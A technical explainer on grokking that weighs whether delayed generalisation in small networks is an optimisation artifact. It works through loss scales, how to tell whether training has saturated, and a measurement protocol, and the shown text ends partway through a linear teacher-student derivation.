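# Is Grokking an Optimisation Artifact? What Training-Loss and Validation Curves Show

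## Grokking and the claim that it is an optimisation artifact

Grokking is a rise in a neural network's accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described it in small networks that learned arithmetic from incomplete tables. In the best-known run, the network got nearly every training equation right within a thousand updates, did no better than chance on the rest of the table for about a hundred times as long, and eventually got almost all of it right. Practitioners, by contrast, expect the two accuracies to improve more or less together, and many stop training once accuracy on unseen examples stops improving.

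Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, ask what drives the later improvement in accuracy on unseen examples if the training loss, the error score that training aims to reduce, is already near zero. They sort the proposed answers into eleven groups. There is also a deflationary view that grokking is an artifact of optimisation. On this view, nothing special happens during the delay. The loss is still falling, or someone set up the training badly, and accuracy on unseen examples catches up when optimisation finishes.

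### What the curves measure

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using a set of examples called the *training set*. The *validation set*, often called the test set or held-out set, contains examples that training never uses, normally from the same source. *Accuracy* is the share of examples a network gets right, and a network *overfits* when it does well on the training set but badly on the validation set.

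Accuracy changes in jumps, one example at a time, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Training works instead on a *loss*, a number that changes smoothly with the weights and shrinks as the outputs approach the right answers. *Squared error*, the squared distance between output and target, is one such loss. Classifiers mostly use *cross-entropy*. The network gives each possible answer a raw score, its *logit*, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that lands on the correct answer:

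$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit for answer $c$, and $y$ is the correct answer. The *training loss* is the average of this number over the training set, with no penalty on the weights.

*Gradient descent* repeatedly moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each move is a step, and the learning rate sets its length. Adam, a popular variant, adapts the length separately for each weight. *Weight decay* steadily shrinks the weights during training. In the simplest case, this amounts to minimising a *regularised objective*, which is the training loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. This objective can fall as the weights shrink, even if the training loss stays the same.

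Cross-entropy can also vary widely while accuracy stays the same. If a problem has 97 possible answers and the correct logit exceeds each of the other 96 by the same margin $m$, the answer is right whenever $m$ is above zero, and the loss is $\log(1 + 96e^{-m})$. With a margin barely above zero, the loss is close to $\log 97$, about 4.6, which is the loss of a uniform guess. A margin of 5 brings it to about 0.5, a margin of 10 to 0.004, and a margin of 20 to 0.0000002. Accuracy is 100% in all these cases. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) state more generally in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that a network that has fitted its training set can have any cross-entropy between zero and the loss of the uniform guess.

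### The founding experiment

Power and colleagues built their datasets from tables of binary operations, such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. The most widely reproduced run uses division modulo 97. Dividing $x$ by $y$ modulo 97 means finding the number $z$ from 0 to 96 for which $y$ times $z$ leaves remainder $x$ when divided by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1. Zero cannot be a divisor, which leaves 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. A random half of them formed the training set and the other half the validation set.

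The network received each number as a separate abstract symbol, not as digits, so nothing in the input indicated that 49 comes after 48. It could learn how the symbols were related only from the equations in which they appeared, a task the paper compares to solving a Sudoku.

The network was a tiny transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads, and about 400,000 weights outside the embedding tables that turn symbols into vectors. That is more than eighty weights per training equation, enough to memorise them easily. In a separate test on a binary operation, up to 3,000 training equations had answers taken from other equations. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy, at about the same point in training as with correct answers.

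For the division run, they used Adam without weight decay and allowed a million steps. Most of their other experiments used weight decay and a budget of 100,000 steps. They say they left out weight decay here to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. That choice matters when people cite the curve as evidence about neural networks in general.

Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Validation accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. This final rise was gradual, taking up about nine tenths of the run, but it looks abrupt in plots of the run because they put the steps on a logarithmic axis.

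The loss curves are less well known but more informative. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Researchers had already seen validation losses that fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent. Power and colleagues suspected that theirs was a different effect, partly because the second fall came so long after the training loss first became very small, and partly because validation accuracy never got worse along the way. But the training loss could have been very small and still falling, and the claim that grokking is an optimisation artifact depends on that possibility.

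They also measured how the delay depends on the amount of data, using a different operation, the composition of permutations of five objects, which gives a table of 14,400 equations. For each training set size, they took the median number of steps needed to reach 99% validation accuracy over seven runs, with a budget of 500,000 steps. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a factor of between five and eight over the five points from 30% down to 25%. The time to reach 99% *training* accuracy stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and if anything got shorter as the data shrank.

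With plenty of data, training and validation curves stayed close together. For one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, the networks memorised the training examples but did not generalise within the training budget, even when they trained on 95% of the table. Fitting the training set and then training for many more steps therefore does not guarantee a late rise in validation accuracy, and any explanation of the delay must also allow for runs without one.

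### Three claims in one reading

"Grokking" began as an informal label and is still fairly loosely defined. It refers to validation accuracy reaching a high level long after training accuracy does. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that researchers now call a curve more "grokking-like" when the gap is longer, the training accuracy is closer to perfect, or the final jump is more abrupt. The *generalisation delay* is the number of steps between the two accuracies crossing stated thresholds. These thresholds differ between papers, so a run can count as grokking in one paper but not in another. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, count a run as grokking when both accuracies pass 90% within 100,000 steps but at least 1,000 steps apart. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment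 of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, require both accuracies to finish at 95% or more, with validation accuracy still under 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%.

People use "artifact" even more loosely. They may mean that the training loss is still falling, that accuracy is a misleading metric to plot, or that the training setup was poor. Each claim has different evidence for and against it.

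**The still-falling-loss claim** is that validation accuracy rises late only because the optimiser is still reducing training loss. It starts from the arithmetic above. Tian and colleagues explain that training accuracy measures only whether the predicted answer is right, so 100% accuracy implies neither zero cross-entropy nor a zero gradient, and the optimiser keeps changing the weights. The claim also requires that the loss keeps falling throughout the delay, and that this fall is what leads the network to weights that also work for the validation set.

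The word "only" makes the last premise the hardest to establish. Tian and colleagues think the falling loss helps to move the weights, but that the root cause of the delay is a mismatch between the weights that suit the training examples and those that suit the validation examples. One can therefore accept that a falling loss moves the weights and still deny that it explains why the network fitted the training set so long before it generalised.

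If the claim is right, accuracy saturation and loss saturation, which are easy to confuse, should be far apart. *Accuracy saturation* is the point after which training accuracy stays at or near 100%. *Loss saturation* is the point after which training loss no longer falls by more than a stated amount on a logarithmic scale. A linear scale would hide a drop from 0.004 to 0.0000002 when the loss starts at 4.6. The claim predicts that training loss keeps falling on the logarithmic plot throughout the delay before validation accuracy rises, and that loss saturation comes no earlier than that rise. A run in which validation accuracy climbs from chance to near 100% while training loss stays level or increases would be direct evidence against the claim.

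A falling training loss during the delay, on the other hand, is weak evidence that the optimiser is finding a better rule, because the plot looks much the same if the optimiser is only inflating the logits of the old one. Multiplying all logits by a factor above one, called *logit scaling*, lowers the loss on every correctly answered example without changing any answer. In the 97-answer example, doubling a margin of 10 this way cuts the loss about 20,000-fold and leaves validation accuracy unchanged.

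**The accuracy-threshold claim** is that the sudden rise in accuracy comes from how accuracy is measured. Each answer is scored as right or wrong, so accuracy can stay low for a long time while the loss changes smoothly, then shoot up when many examples cross the threshold within a short stretch. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) argue for this in a simple linear model in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, describing the sharp rise as "an artifact of the accuracy measure". They explain the gap between the two curves by the fact that validation loss falls more slowly than training loss, because the gradients come from the training loss.

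Validation accuracy can rise long after training accuracy without any sudden change in the model. Suppose validation loss is always a hundred times training loss, both fall tenfold every 1,000 steps, and answers count as correct once the loss drops below a fixed level. Training accuracy then rises 2,000 steps before validation accuracy. If both losses fell a hundred times more slowly, the delay would be 200,000 steps.

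The claim assumes that training and validation loss both change smoothly and reach the threshold at different times. If so, validation loss should decline steadily throughout the delay, with no turn where accuracy jumps, and moving the threshold should move the jump. A validation loss that stays high or climbs for most of the delay, and only turns down late, would be evidence against the claim.

The division run already has such a curve, and its validation loss rose for nearly 100,000 steps. That rules out the simplest version of the claim for that run, but it may not rule out a subtler one, because cross-entropy on a *wrong* answer grows with the logits. If a wrong answer leads the correct one by 5, the loss is above 5, and doubling the logits raises it above 10. Growing logits could therefore raise validation loss even while the correct answer moved from, say, fortieth place to second.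 A measure that ignores the scale of the logits, such as the rank of the correct answer, would be a fairer test than the loss.

Some researchers avoid the issue by defining grokking without accuracy. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) describes a training loss that falls early without a matching fall in test loss, followed by later generalisation. The choice of accuracy threshold cannot create or remove this delay. Jeffares and van der Schaar nonetheless cite the same paper for the observation that much of the visual drama comes from the choice of metric, and that loss plots are less remarkable. A single run can show both a delay in the loss and an exaggerated jump in accuracy.

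**The poor-optimisation claim** is that a badly chosen optimiser, learning rate or initialisation (the random weights from which training starts) causes the delay in generalisation, which would vanish in a well-optimised model. The claim's standard wording comes from Liu and colleagues, who suggested that grokking is "an undesirable phase that stems from improperly tuned hyperparameters" (the settings that people choose before training begins). They also speak of "de-delaying" generalisation by choosing better hyperparameters.

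This claim predicts a pattern across many runs, while the other two concern the shape of the curves within a single run. Across a sweep of the settings, training and validation accuracy should rise together where the settings are well tuned, and a gap should open between them as the settings get worse. Settings certainly matter, since Power and colleagues themselves found that the choice of optimiser changed how much data their networks needed.

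The claim is hard to assess without a definition of "well-optimised". If it means driving the training loss down quickly, the division network qualifies, because it fitted its training set in under 1,000 steps. Power and colleagues themselves distinguished their result from a similar-looking learning curve in a 2015 paper by Neelakantan and colleagues, on the grounds that the earlier curve had to do with difficulty in optimising, whereas theirs concerned generalisation. If "well-optimised" means reaching high validation accuracy quickly, the claim becomes nearly true by definition once one quick setting exists, and it no longer explains anything about the slow ones. A useful test needs a standard that can be applied without looking at the delay, such as the lowest regularised objective within a fixed budget. A run that did best by that standard and still generalised tens of thousands of steps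 late would be evidence against the claim.

### Why the claims stand or fall separately

Either claim could be true without the other. A network might start with very large weights, fit its training set at once and then stay at a constant training loss while weight decay slowly shrinks the weights, until validation accuracy rises. The still-falling-loss claim is false of this network, but the poor-optimisation claim may well be true if smaller starting weights would have removed the delay. In another network, training loss might fall throughout the delay and level off just as validation accuracy reaches its ceiling, with no available setting that removes the delay. The still-falling-loss claim would then fit the curves, but the poor-optimisation claim would be false.

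The accuracy-threshold claim could be true or false of either network. In the first, validation loss might fall smoothly throughout the run, in which case the late jump in accuracy would come from the threshold. It might equally stay high for most of the run and then collapse, and the training curve would look the same. Both claims can also be true at once. If training and validation loss both decline smoothly towards zero, and accuracy counts the examples that pass a fixed threshold, then training loss is still falling and the threshold shapes the jump.

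Learning curves alone often cannot distinguish such cases. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) illustrates this in a simple solvable setting where high training accuracy, learning a useful feature and high test accuracy are distinct events, and the gaps between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar. Even when the model's weight on the useful feature is nearly right, leftover contributions from irrelevant features can limit test accuracy. Bertolotti and Cazzola likewise conclude that the mechanisms in their survey are not mutually exclusive and may operate at different stages of training.

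Both sides of the artifact dispute can therefore produce a decisive experiment and still disagree, because their experiments test different claims. Showing that validation accuracy rises while training loss is flat refutes the claim that the loss was still falling in that run, but it doesn't show whether a better initialisation would have eliminated the delay. Eliminating the delay with a better initialisation likewise doesn't establish that the training loss was still falling in the original run.

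### Tuning a delay away

The most common mistake in these arguments is to conclude that the delay was never real because it disappears under other settings. Its disappearance is evidence about what causes the delay, but the delay is real if the gap on the plot corresponds to something in the network's behaviour.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, study ridge regression, which fits a linear function with a penalty on the size of its coefficients. They train the model by gradient descent with weight decay and prove that it overfits early, generalises poorly for long afterwards, and eventually reaches arbitrarily small error on new data. They also show that the right choice of hyperparameters can lengthen or eliminate the delay, so it depends on the training settings even though it provably occurs under the stated conditions. The result concerns the error itself, so it does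 not depend on counting answers as right or wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that grokking comes from specific training conditions and is not an inherent failure of deep learning. This conclusion plays down grokking to some extent, but it is much weaker than the claim that nothing happens.

A delay that disappears when training conditions change is not necessarily an artifact of optimisation. More data or stronger regularisation will often remove ordinary overfitting, and nobody concludes from this that the overfitted networks were generalising all along. The delay in the tables of Power and colleagues also shrinks when the training set grows, and training set size is not an optimiser setting. If disappearing under changed conditions made the delay an artifact of optimisation, the same reasoning would make it an artifact of data collection.

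A setting that removes the delay solves the problem for an engineer whose network is slow to generalise. Researchers who study these small networks to learn how a general solution replaces a memorised one still need to know what changed in the weights during the 100,000 steps when validation accuracy barely moved.

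## How to tell whether training has saturated

Researchers often treat a network as finished with its training set once training accuracy levels off. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), a study of transformers that combine synthetic facts, reports saturation at about step 14,000. By then training accuracy had passed 99%, while accuracy on unseen combinations of the same facts had not exceeded 9.2%. Reaching near-perfect accuracy on those combinations took around fifty times as many steps as fitting the training set. Because these figures measure only accuracy, they can't confirm or rule out the claim that training loss was still falling after accuracy levelled off.

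### Perfect accuracy at almost any loss

In the earlier 97-answer example, a network can get every training example right with a cross-entropy just under ln 97, about 4.57. Trained networks sometimes have a high loss despite perfect accuracy. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained small networks on addition modulo 31 that answered every training example correctly with a loss of about 1.5, which means a typical probability of only 22% on the correct answer.

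Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero while the logits are finite, because every wrong answer keeps some probability and the correct answer always gets less than 1. A loss of exactly zero in a training log is the result of rounding. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1.00000003 to 1, so the computed loss drops to zero once the correct logit leads by roughly 20.

A network can reach perfect accuracy and stay there while its loss keeps shrinking, in principle forever. An appendix to *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* plots both accuracy and loss for modular arithmetic, and the network ends with perfect accuracy and a loss still above zero. Saying that the loss has saturated is therefore meaningful only with a stated tolerance and stretch of training.

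### A tenfold fall that looks flat

Tian and colleagues measured how far the training loss falls after training accuracy saturates. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, about 4,700 equations, and used all of them in every update. They used no weight decay, so training minimised only the training loss. Training accuracy reached 100% around epoch 1,000, when the loss was about 0.002. By the time validation accuracy approached 99%, the loss had fallen to about 0.0002. The loss curve oscillates, and they read the decline from its envelope.

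Because the loss is the average negative log probability of the correct answer, it converts directly into a typical (geometric mean) probability. A fall in loss from 0.002 to 0.0002 raised this probability only slightly, from 99.80% to 99.98%. If the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by the same margin, a tenfold fall at this level means that the margin grew by ln 10, or about 2.3. With 97 possible answers, multiplying every logit by about 1.2 would produce that increase without changing any of the network's answers.

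The scale of the loss axis determines whether this fall is visible. On a linear axis that runs from 0 to 5 and is 10 centimetres tall, the drop from 0.002 to 0.0002 takes up about 0.04 millimetres, less than the thickness of the plotted line. On a logarithmic axis of the same height, running from 10 down to 0.0001, it takes up 2 centimetres. Someone who saw only the linear plot would conclude that the loss flattened early and stayed flat, although the logarithmic plot shows it still falling when the network generalised.

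A logarithmic axis is better for testing the claim that the training loss is still falling, because training can still change the model when the loss is small. Adam normalises its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so its steps do not necessarily shrink tenfold when the gradient does.

The measurement by Tian and colleagues shows that training had not stopped at epoch 1,000. It is weaker evidence that the falling loss accounts for the delay, because it compares the loss at only two points, when training accuracy saturated and near the end of the validation rise. The tenfold fall could have happened entirely before validation accuracy began to rise, entirely during the rise, or evenly across both periods. A third reading, at the start of the rise, would distinguish these cases.

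Tian and colleagues add that the decline may be harder to see on real-world data. Wrong labels can limit how low the loss goes, so a value near 0.002 may already be close to the lowest achievable. Modular arithmetic has no wrong labels, so the loss can keep falling.

Label noise makes a floor on the training loss unavoidable only when the same input appears with different answers. Otherwise, a large network can memorise the wrong labels, as the networks of Power and colleagues did when thousands of their training equations had swapped answers, and its training loss can still approach zero. If 1% of the copies of an input carry a different label, the best possible average loss on that input is 0.056, nearly thirty times the value at which Tian and colleagues began counting. Language data has such conflicts throughout, because many sentences can continue in several ways.

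### Plots made to test the artifact reading

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, plotted the training loss to check whether late generalisation was "simply a result of the training loss continuing to decrease". Their networks learned to turn English statements into questions. The training sentences and the out-of-distribution set came from a 2020 study by McCoy, Frank and Linzen. A rule based on word order and a rule based on grammatical structure both fit all the training sentences, but only the structural rule works on the out-of-distribution set. Murty and colleagues trained networks of five depths for 300,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each depth.

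They report that the training loss "fully" flattened at around 10,000 steps. At the best depth, average accuracy on the out-of-distribution set was below 40% when earlier studies would have stopped training, and rose to a little under 90% by the end. They also found that networks of all depths ended at about the same training loss, including those that rarely learned the structural rule, and concluded that poor optimisation did not explain those failures.

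The early plateau differs from the one in modular arithmetic. With eight sentences per step, 10,000 steps cover 80,000 of the 100,000 training sentences, so the loss flattened before the networks had seen the whole training set once. They can hardly have reached the plateau by memorising individual sentences. They had found a rule that worked on new sentences of the familiar kind, and later switched to a different rule.

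It is less certain that the loss was flat in the sense that matters here. Murty and colleagues state no tolerance, and their networks are language models, trained to predict the next word. If the plotted average includes words that nobody could predict, it has a floor, and changes near that floor are hard to see even on a logarithmic axis. For example, if unpredictable words contribute 1.0 to the loss while the rest falls from 0.002 to 0.0002, the total falls by less than 0.2%. Plotting the loss on only the first word of the question, which they used to score accuracy, would avoid the problem.

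Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) report the best-known flat stretch in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with strong weight decay, for 40,000 epochs. They report that training and test loss both stayed flat from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, and that test loss then dropped sharply by epoch 14,000. It ended at about 0.00000024. They made the plot to track how the network's internal algorithm formed, not to test whether grokking is an optimisation artifact. Still, 8,000 epochs of flat training loss before the drop are hard to reconcile with the claim that a falling loss was all that happened during the wait. This is only a partial test, because the flat period they describe doesn't include the drop itself.

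A claim that the training loss is flat needs a number. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that extending training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 epochs left the training loss almost unchanged while test accuracy rose dramatically. But the tenfold fall in loss in Tian and colleagues' run would also look like almost no change on a linear axis, so we can't tell from this description alone whether the loss had saturated.

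Kumar and Sankaranarayanan supply the number. They measure the relative variation $v$ of the training loss over a stretch of training, which is the gap between its highest and lowest values divided by the lowest:

$$v = \frac{L_{\text{high}} - L_{\text{low}}}{L_{\text{low}}}$$

They compute $v$ from the raw loss at every update, since smoothing could remove real changes, and they count a stretch as a plateau if $v$ is at most 10%. The definition works at any level of loss because $v$ depends on the ratio between losses. The fall from 0.002 to 0.0002 gives $v = 9$, or 900%.

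The test was applied to 20 networks with one hidden layer that learned addition modulo 31 from 768 training pairs, with 193 pairs held out. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network classified every training pair correctly at every update, and the loss varied by 6.3 to 7.8%. Over the same updates, accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to between 91.7 and 98.4%. The networks first passed 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

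The researchers used earlier development runs to choose the stretch of training before they drew the 20 starting points and data splits. They therefore could not have searched these runs for a patch that looks flat, which almost any loss curve has. In some later experiments they chose the stretches after the fact, and they don't claim that those are flat.

This is the clearest refutation of the still-falling-loss claim for a particular set of runs, because the validation rise happens within the plateau. But whether the loss is flat during the rise depends partly on the optimiser. The update rule in these runs moves the weights a fixed distance at each step, apart from weight decay, however small the gradient is. When an ordinary gradient scaled to a fixed length replaced this update for the hidden layers of deeper networks, the networks still generalised, but the loss kept falling as they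 did.

### Which loss to plot

Much of the disagreement about saturation comes from plotting different quantities as "training loss". Many networks train on small random batches, and training programs usually print the loss on the latest batch. In a batch of eight, one example with a loss of 4 adds 0.5 to the average, so at the level of 0.002 a curve of these losses is mostly noise. The loss over the whole training set, computed separately with the weights held fixed, does not have this problem.

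Training on the whole set at once also helps. Hu, Zhou and Yu did this in *Exploring Grokking* (2024) to get smoother curves and fewer "slingshots", the sudden spikes in training loss that often appear late in such runs. It doesn't remove every spike, and the full-batch run of Tian and colleagues still has some. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, adds another distortion, because a loss recorded with dropout on describes only the remaining parts, while validation accuracy normally describes the complete network. Tian and colleagues trained with a dropout rate of 10%.

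The mean loss can also hide a few poorly fitted examples. Over 4,700 examples, a mean loss of 0.002 is a total of 9.4. That total could be spread evenly or come from about fourteen examples that the network gets right with a probability barely above one half, while it is certain of all the others. A tenfold fall in the mean loss means something different in each case. Plotting the smallest margin in the training set next to the mean loss distinguishes the two cases.

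Weight decay creates a further ambiguity. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the weights $w$, the regularised objective is

$$J(w) = L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $L$ is the training loss. In the run of Nanda and colleagues, the sum of squared weights fell during the 8,000 epochs in which the training loss was level. A plot of $J$ would have sloped downwards, while a plot of $L$ was flat. Someone who looks at $J$ can truthfully say that optimisation was unfinished. But the still-falling-loss claim is about $L$, and a shrinking penalty is a different explanation of the delay, one that many grokking researchers already accept.

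Most grokking experiments use AdamW, the version of Adam that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Hu and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent in plain gradient descent but not in adaptive methods such as Adam, so $J$ is not exactly what AdamW minimises. Plotting $L$ and the size of the weights as separate curves avoids the issue.

### Dating the delay

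The size of a generalisation delay depends on the thresholds used to measure it. Hu and colleagues trained a transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 200 steps. Validation accuracy surged at around step 6,000, a delay of about 5,800 steps, and reached 100% at step 9,100, a delay of about 8,900. In the division run of Power and colleagues, validation accuracy rose much more gradually, and the choice of thresholds can change the delay nearly tenfold.

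Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, define the delay for a run with random seed $s$ as

$$\Delta E_s = \max\{0,\; E_{\text{val},s} - E_{\text{train},s}\}$$

where $E_{\text{train},s}$ is the first epoch with training accuracy of at least 99%, and $E_{\text{val},s}$ is the first with validation accuracy of at least 98%. They set the validation threshold lower because some runs stayed above 98% for many epochs before they caught up with training accuracy. Equal thresholds would have counted those runs as grokking, although the two accuracies were never more than a couple of points apart.

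*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) records when training and validation accuracy each first exceed 0% and first reach 100%. These four times separate the wait before accuracy starts rising from the rise itself, which a single delay figure cannot do. But the 0% threshold is unreliable, because a network that guesses among 97 answers gets about 1% right by chance. A threshold such as 10% is a safer sign that the rise has started.

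The first crossing can also be too early a marker of accuracy saturation. In all 20 of the runs by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan described above, the network fitted the whole training set, then got a few training pairs wrong again for a while.

The logging interval limits how precisely we can time when accuracy crosses a threshold. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 80% for both accuracies, on a test with two options per question, and saves the network every 100 steps. Each crossing could therefore have happened up to 100 steps before it appears in the log. That error is negligible for a delay of 10,000 steps but serious for one of 200. Separately, accuracy thresholds might create a delay by themselves, and choosing a different percentage would not settle whether they do.

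### Averages over random seeds

Runs with different random seeds generalise at different times, so averaging them can make sudden jumps look gradual. If five runs jump almost instantly from 0 to 100% accuracy, one every 10,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 50,000, their average climbs in a staircase over 40,000 steps. Murty and colleagues plot an average of ten seeds, so the gradual rise in their curve does not show how gradual the individual runs were.

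The average loss across runs can be misleading because the largest value dominates it. Nine runs at a loss of 0.000001 and one at 0.01 average about 0.001, and that average will look flat while the one bad run is stuck, even if the other nine are still improving. The median or an average of the logarithms is more informative, and showing every run, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do, is better still.

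Song and Ye report the *smallest* delay over ten seeds because they want to find the model size from which every run has a delay, so a single run without one should make the figure zero. This minimum understates the typical delay and is not comparable with a mean from another study. Their separate measurements of memorisation and generalisation times are means that exclude runs that do not reach the threshold within the training budget. If the excluded runs were merely slow, these means are too low.

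### Networks keep changing after they generalise

Even when validation accuracy has finished rising, the network may not have settled. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, audited a practice in which researchers take one measurement of a network's internal structure at the moment it groks and report it as a property of the finished solution. The audit concerns the embedding table, which turns input symbols into vectors, and a quantity called its effective rank:

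$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the table's singular values, which give the strength of each independent direction in it. The effective rank is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and it grows as more directions contribute equally.

Truong trained small networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the overall size of the weights at a different fixed level in each group of runs. He dated grokking to the first step at which median test accuracy reached 90%. In the networks that grokked fastest on addition, the effective rank was about 50 at that step and eventually fell to about 7. Across the groups, measuring the effective rank at grokking typically overestimated its final value by a factor of three to five. For transformers trained to convergence, the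 factor was only 1.3 to 1.5.

The rank took a median of 18,000 further steps to settle for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as grokking had taken. It counts as settled once its distance from its final level is at most 10% of its total drop. The lag was 1.46 times the time to grok with a 5% tolerance and 0.65 times with a 20% tolerance, so Truong relies only on the lag being at least 10,000 steps.

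Measuring rank too early can also hide a real difference between networks. At the moment of grokking, two neighbouring groups had ranks of 46 and 48. In one group, the rank stayed high, ending at about 42, and test accuracy stalled near 99%. The other group's rank fell to about 12.

The audit did not measure whether the training loss was still falling, although its title could easily be taken to support the artifact view. The rank of the embedding can change while the loss is level. The changes the audit documents also come after validation accuracy has risen, so the rise cannot have depended on them. How much of the compression happens before grokking depends on the architecture. In one comparison, a transformer had completed 87% of it by the time it grokked, compared with only 25% for the same transformer with an added normalisation step.

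Truong also found that a level that looks final can be temporary. In some runs with little weight decay, the rank stayed at about 22 after grokking and collapsed to about 4 much later. Training loss can also appear to have settled if the run ends on a temporary plateau.

High validation accuracy may not last. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes training without weight decay for up to ten million steps. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and later fell to 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. Stopping the run at the peak would have missed this decline.

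### A protocol for comparing the curves

The following procedure tests the still-falling-loss claim in a given setup.

1. **Fix the rules on pilot runs.** Choose the accuracy thresholds, the tolerance for a flat loss and the training budget before starting the runs that count. Reasonable defaults are 99% for training accuracy, 10% and 98% for the start and end of the validation rise, and a relative variation of at most 10% for the loss.

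2. **Log the right quantities.** At regular intervals, compute the loss and accuracy over the whole training set and the whole validation set, with dropout off, no weight penalty and 64-bit arithmetic. Record the smallest training margin and the size of the weights as well. Save the raw training loss at every update if the budget allows.

3. **Train well past the rise.** Continue for at least as long again as the network took to generalise. If a run has not generalised when the budget runs out, record its delay as "longer than" the remaining time and keep it in the count.

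4. **Mark three times on each run.** The first, $t_A$, is the step from which training accuracy stays at 99% or above. The others are $t_0$, when validation accuracy passes 10%, and $t_1$, when it passes 98%. The wait runs from $t_A$ to $t_0$, and the rise from $t_0$ to $t_1$. If $t_0$ comes before $t_A$, the run has no wait to explain.

5. **Plot the loss on a logarithmic axis.** Put validation accuracy on the same time axis and draw each seed separately. If the data contain unpredictable answers, estimate the floor and subtract it, or plot the loss only on the answers that the intended rule determines.

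6. **Measure the loss change in the wait and in the rise.** Compute $L(t_A)/L(t_0)$ and $L(t_0)/L(t_1)$, using medians over short stretches around each time so that a spike does not decide the result. Then compute $v$ over both periods from the raw loss.

7. **Compare the result with the claim.** If the loss is flat or rising from $t_A$ to $t_1$, the still-falling-loss claim is false for that run. If it falls during the wait and is flat during the rise, the falling loss may have prepared the change but did not accompany it. If it falls throughout, the claim survives, and the next step is to find out how much of the fall comes from logit scaling.

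8. **Vary the choices.** Repeat the dating with validation thresholds of 90 and 95%, and the flatness test with tolerances of 5 and 20%. Extend one or two runs severalfold to see whether the loss leaves its plateau. Report the median and range over seeds, along with the number of runs that never generalised.

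## How an accuracy threshold can create a delay

Levi and colleagues argue that an accuracy threshold can create a delay, using a model simple enough that formulas give the training and validation loss and accuracy at every step.

### A student that copies a linear teacher

The model consists of a teacher and a student, each with $d$ weights. The teacher's weights are $T$ and the student's are $S$, and for an input $x$ they output the weighted sums $T \cdot x$ and $S \cdot x$. Each coordinate of an input is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The teacher never changes, and its outputs are the correct answers. The student starts with random weights and learns from $N$ examples by gradient descent on the squared error. The basic version has no weight decay. The student has no hidden layers and no features to learn, so learning only means moving $S$ towards $T$.

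The error vector $D = S - T$ determines how well the student does. On an input $x$, the student is off by $D \cdot x$, and averaging the square of this over the training examples gives the training loss:

$$L_{\text{train}} = D^{\top} \Sigma D, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. The validation loss is the same average over all possible inputs. These vary equally in every direction, so their covariance is the identity matrix and the loss is just the squared length of the error vector:

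$$L_{\text{val}} = D^{\top} D = \lVert D \rVert^2$$

With far more examples than dimensions, $\Sigma$ is close to the identity and the two losses nearly agree. With fewer examples, the training inputs happen to vary very little in some directions. An error in such a direction barely affects the training loss but counts in full towards the validation loss.

The size of this mismatch depends on $\lambda = d/N$, the input dimension divided by the number of training examples (earlier, $\lambda$ was the strength of a weight penalty). By the Marchenko–Pastur law, when $d$ and $N$ are large, the variances of the training inputs along the principal directions of $\Sigma$ spread out between $(1-\sqrt{\lambda})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{\lambda})^2$. For $\lambda = 0.1$ they run from 0.47 to 1.73, and for $\lambda = 0.9$ from 0.0026 to 3.8. Levi and colleagues used 1,000 dimensions, so these values of $\lambda$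 correspond to 10,000 and about 1,100 training examples.

### Why validation loss lags behind

If the steps are small, gradient descent shrinks each component of the error at its own speed. After $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the component along a direction with variance $\nu$ has shrunk by a factor of $e^{-2\eta\nu t}$. Levi and colleagues assume that the initial error is spread evenly over the directions. With their starting weights its squared length is about 1, so the losses are averages over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution of $\nu$:

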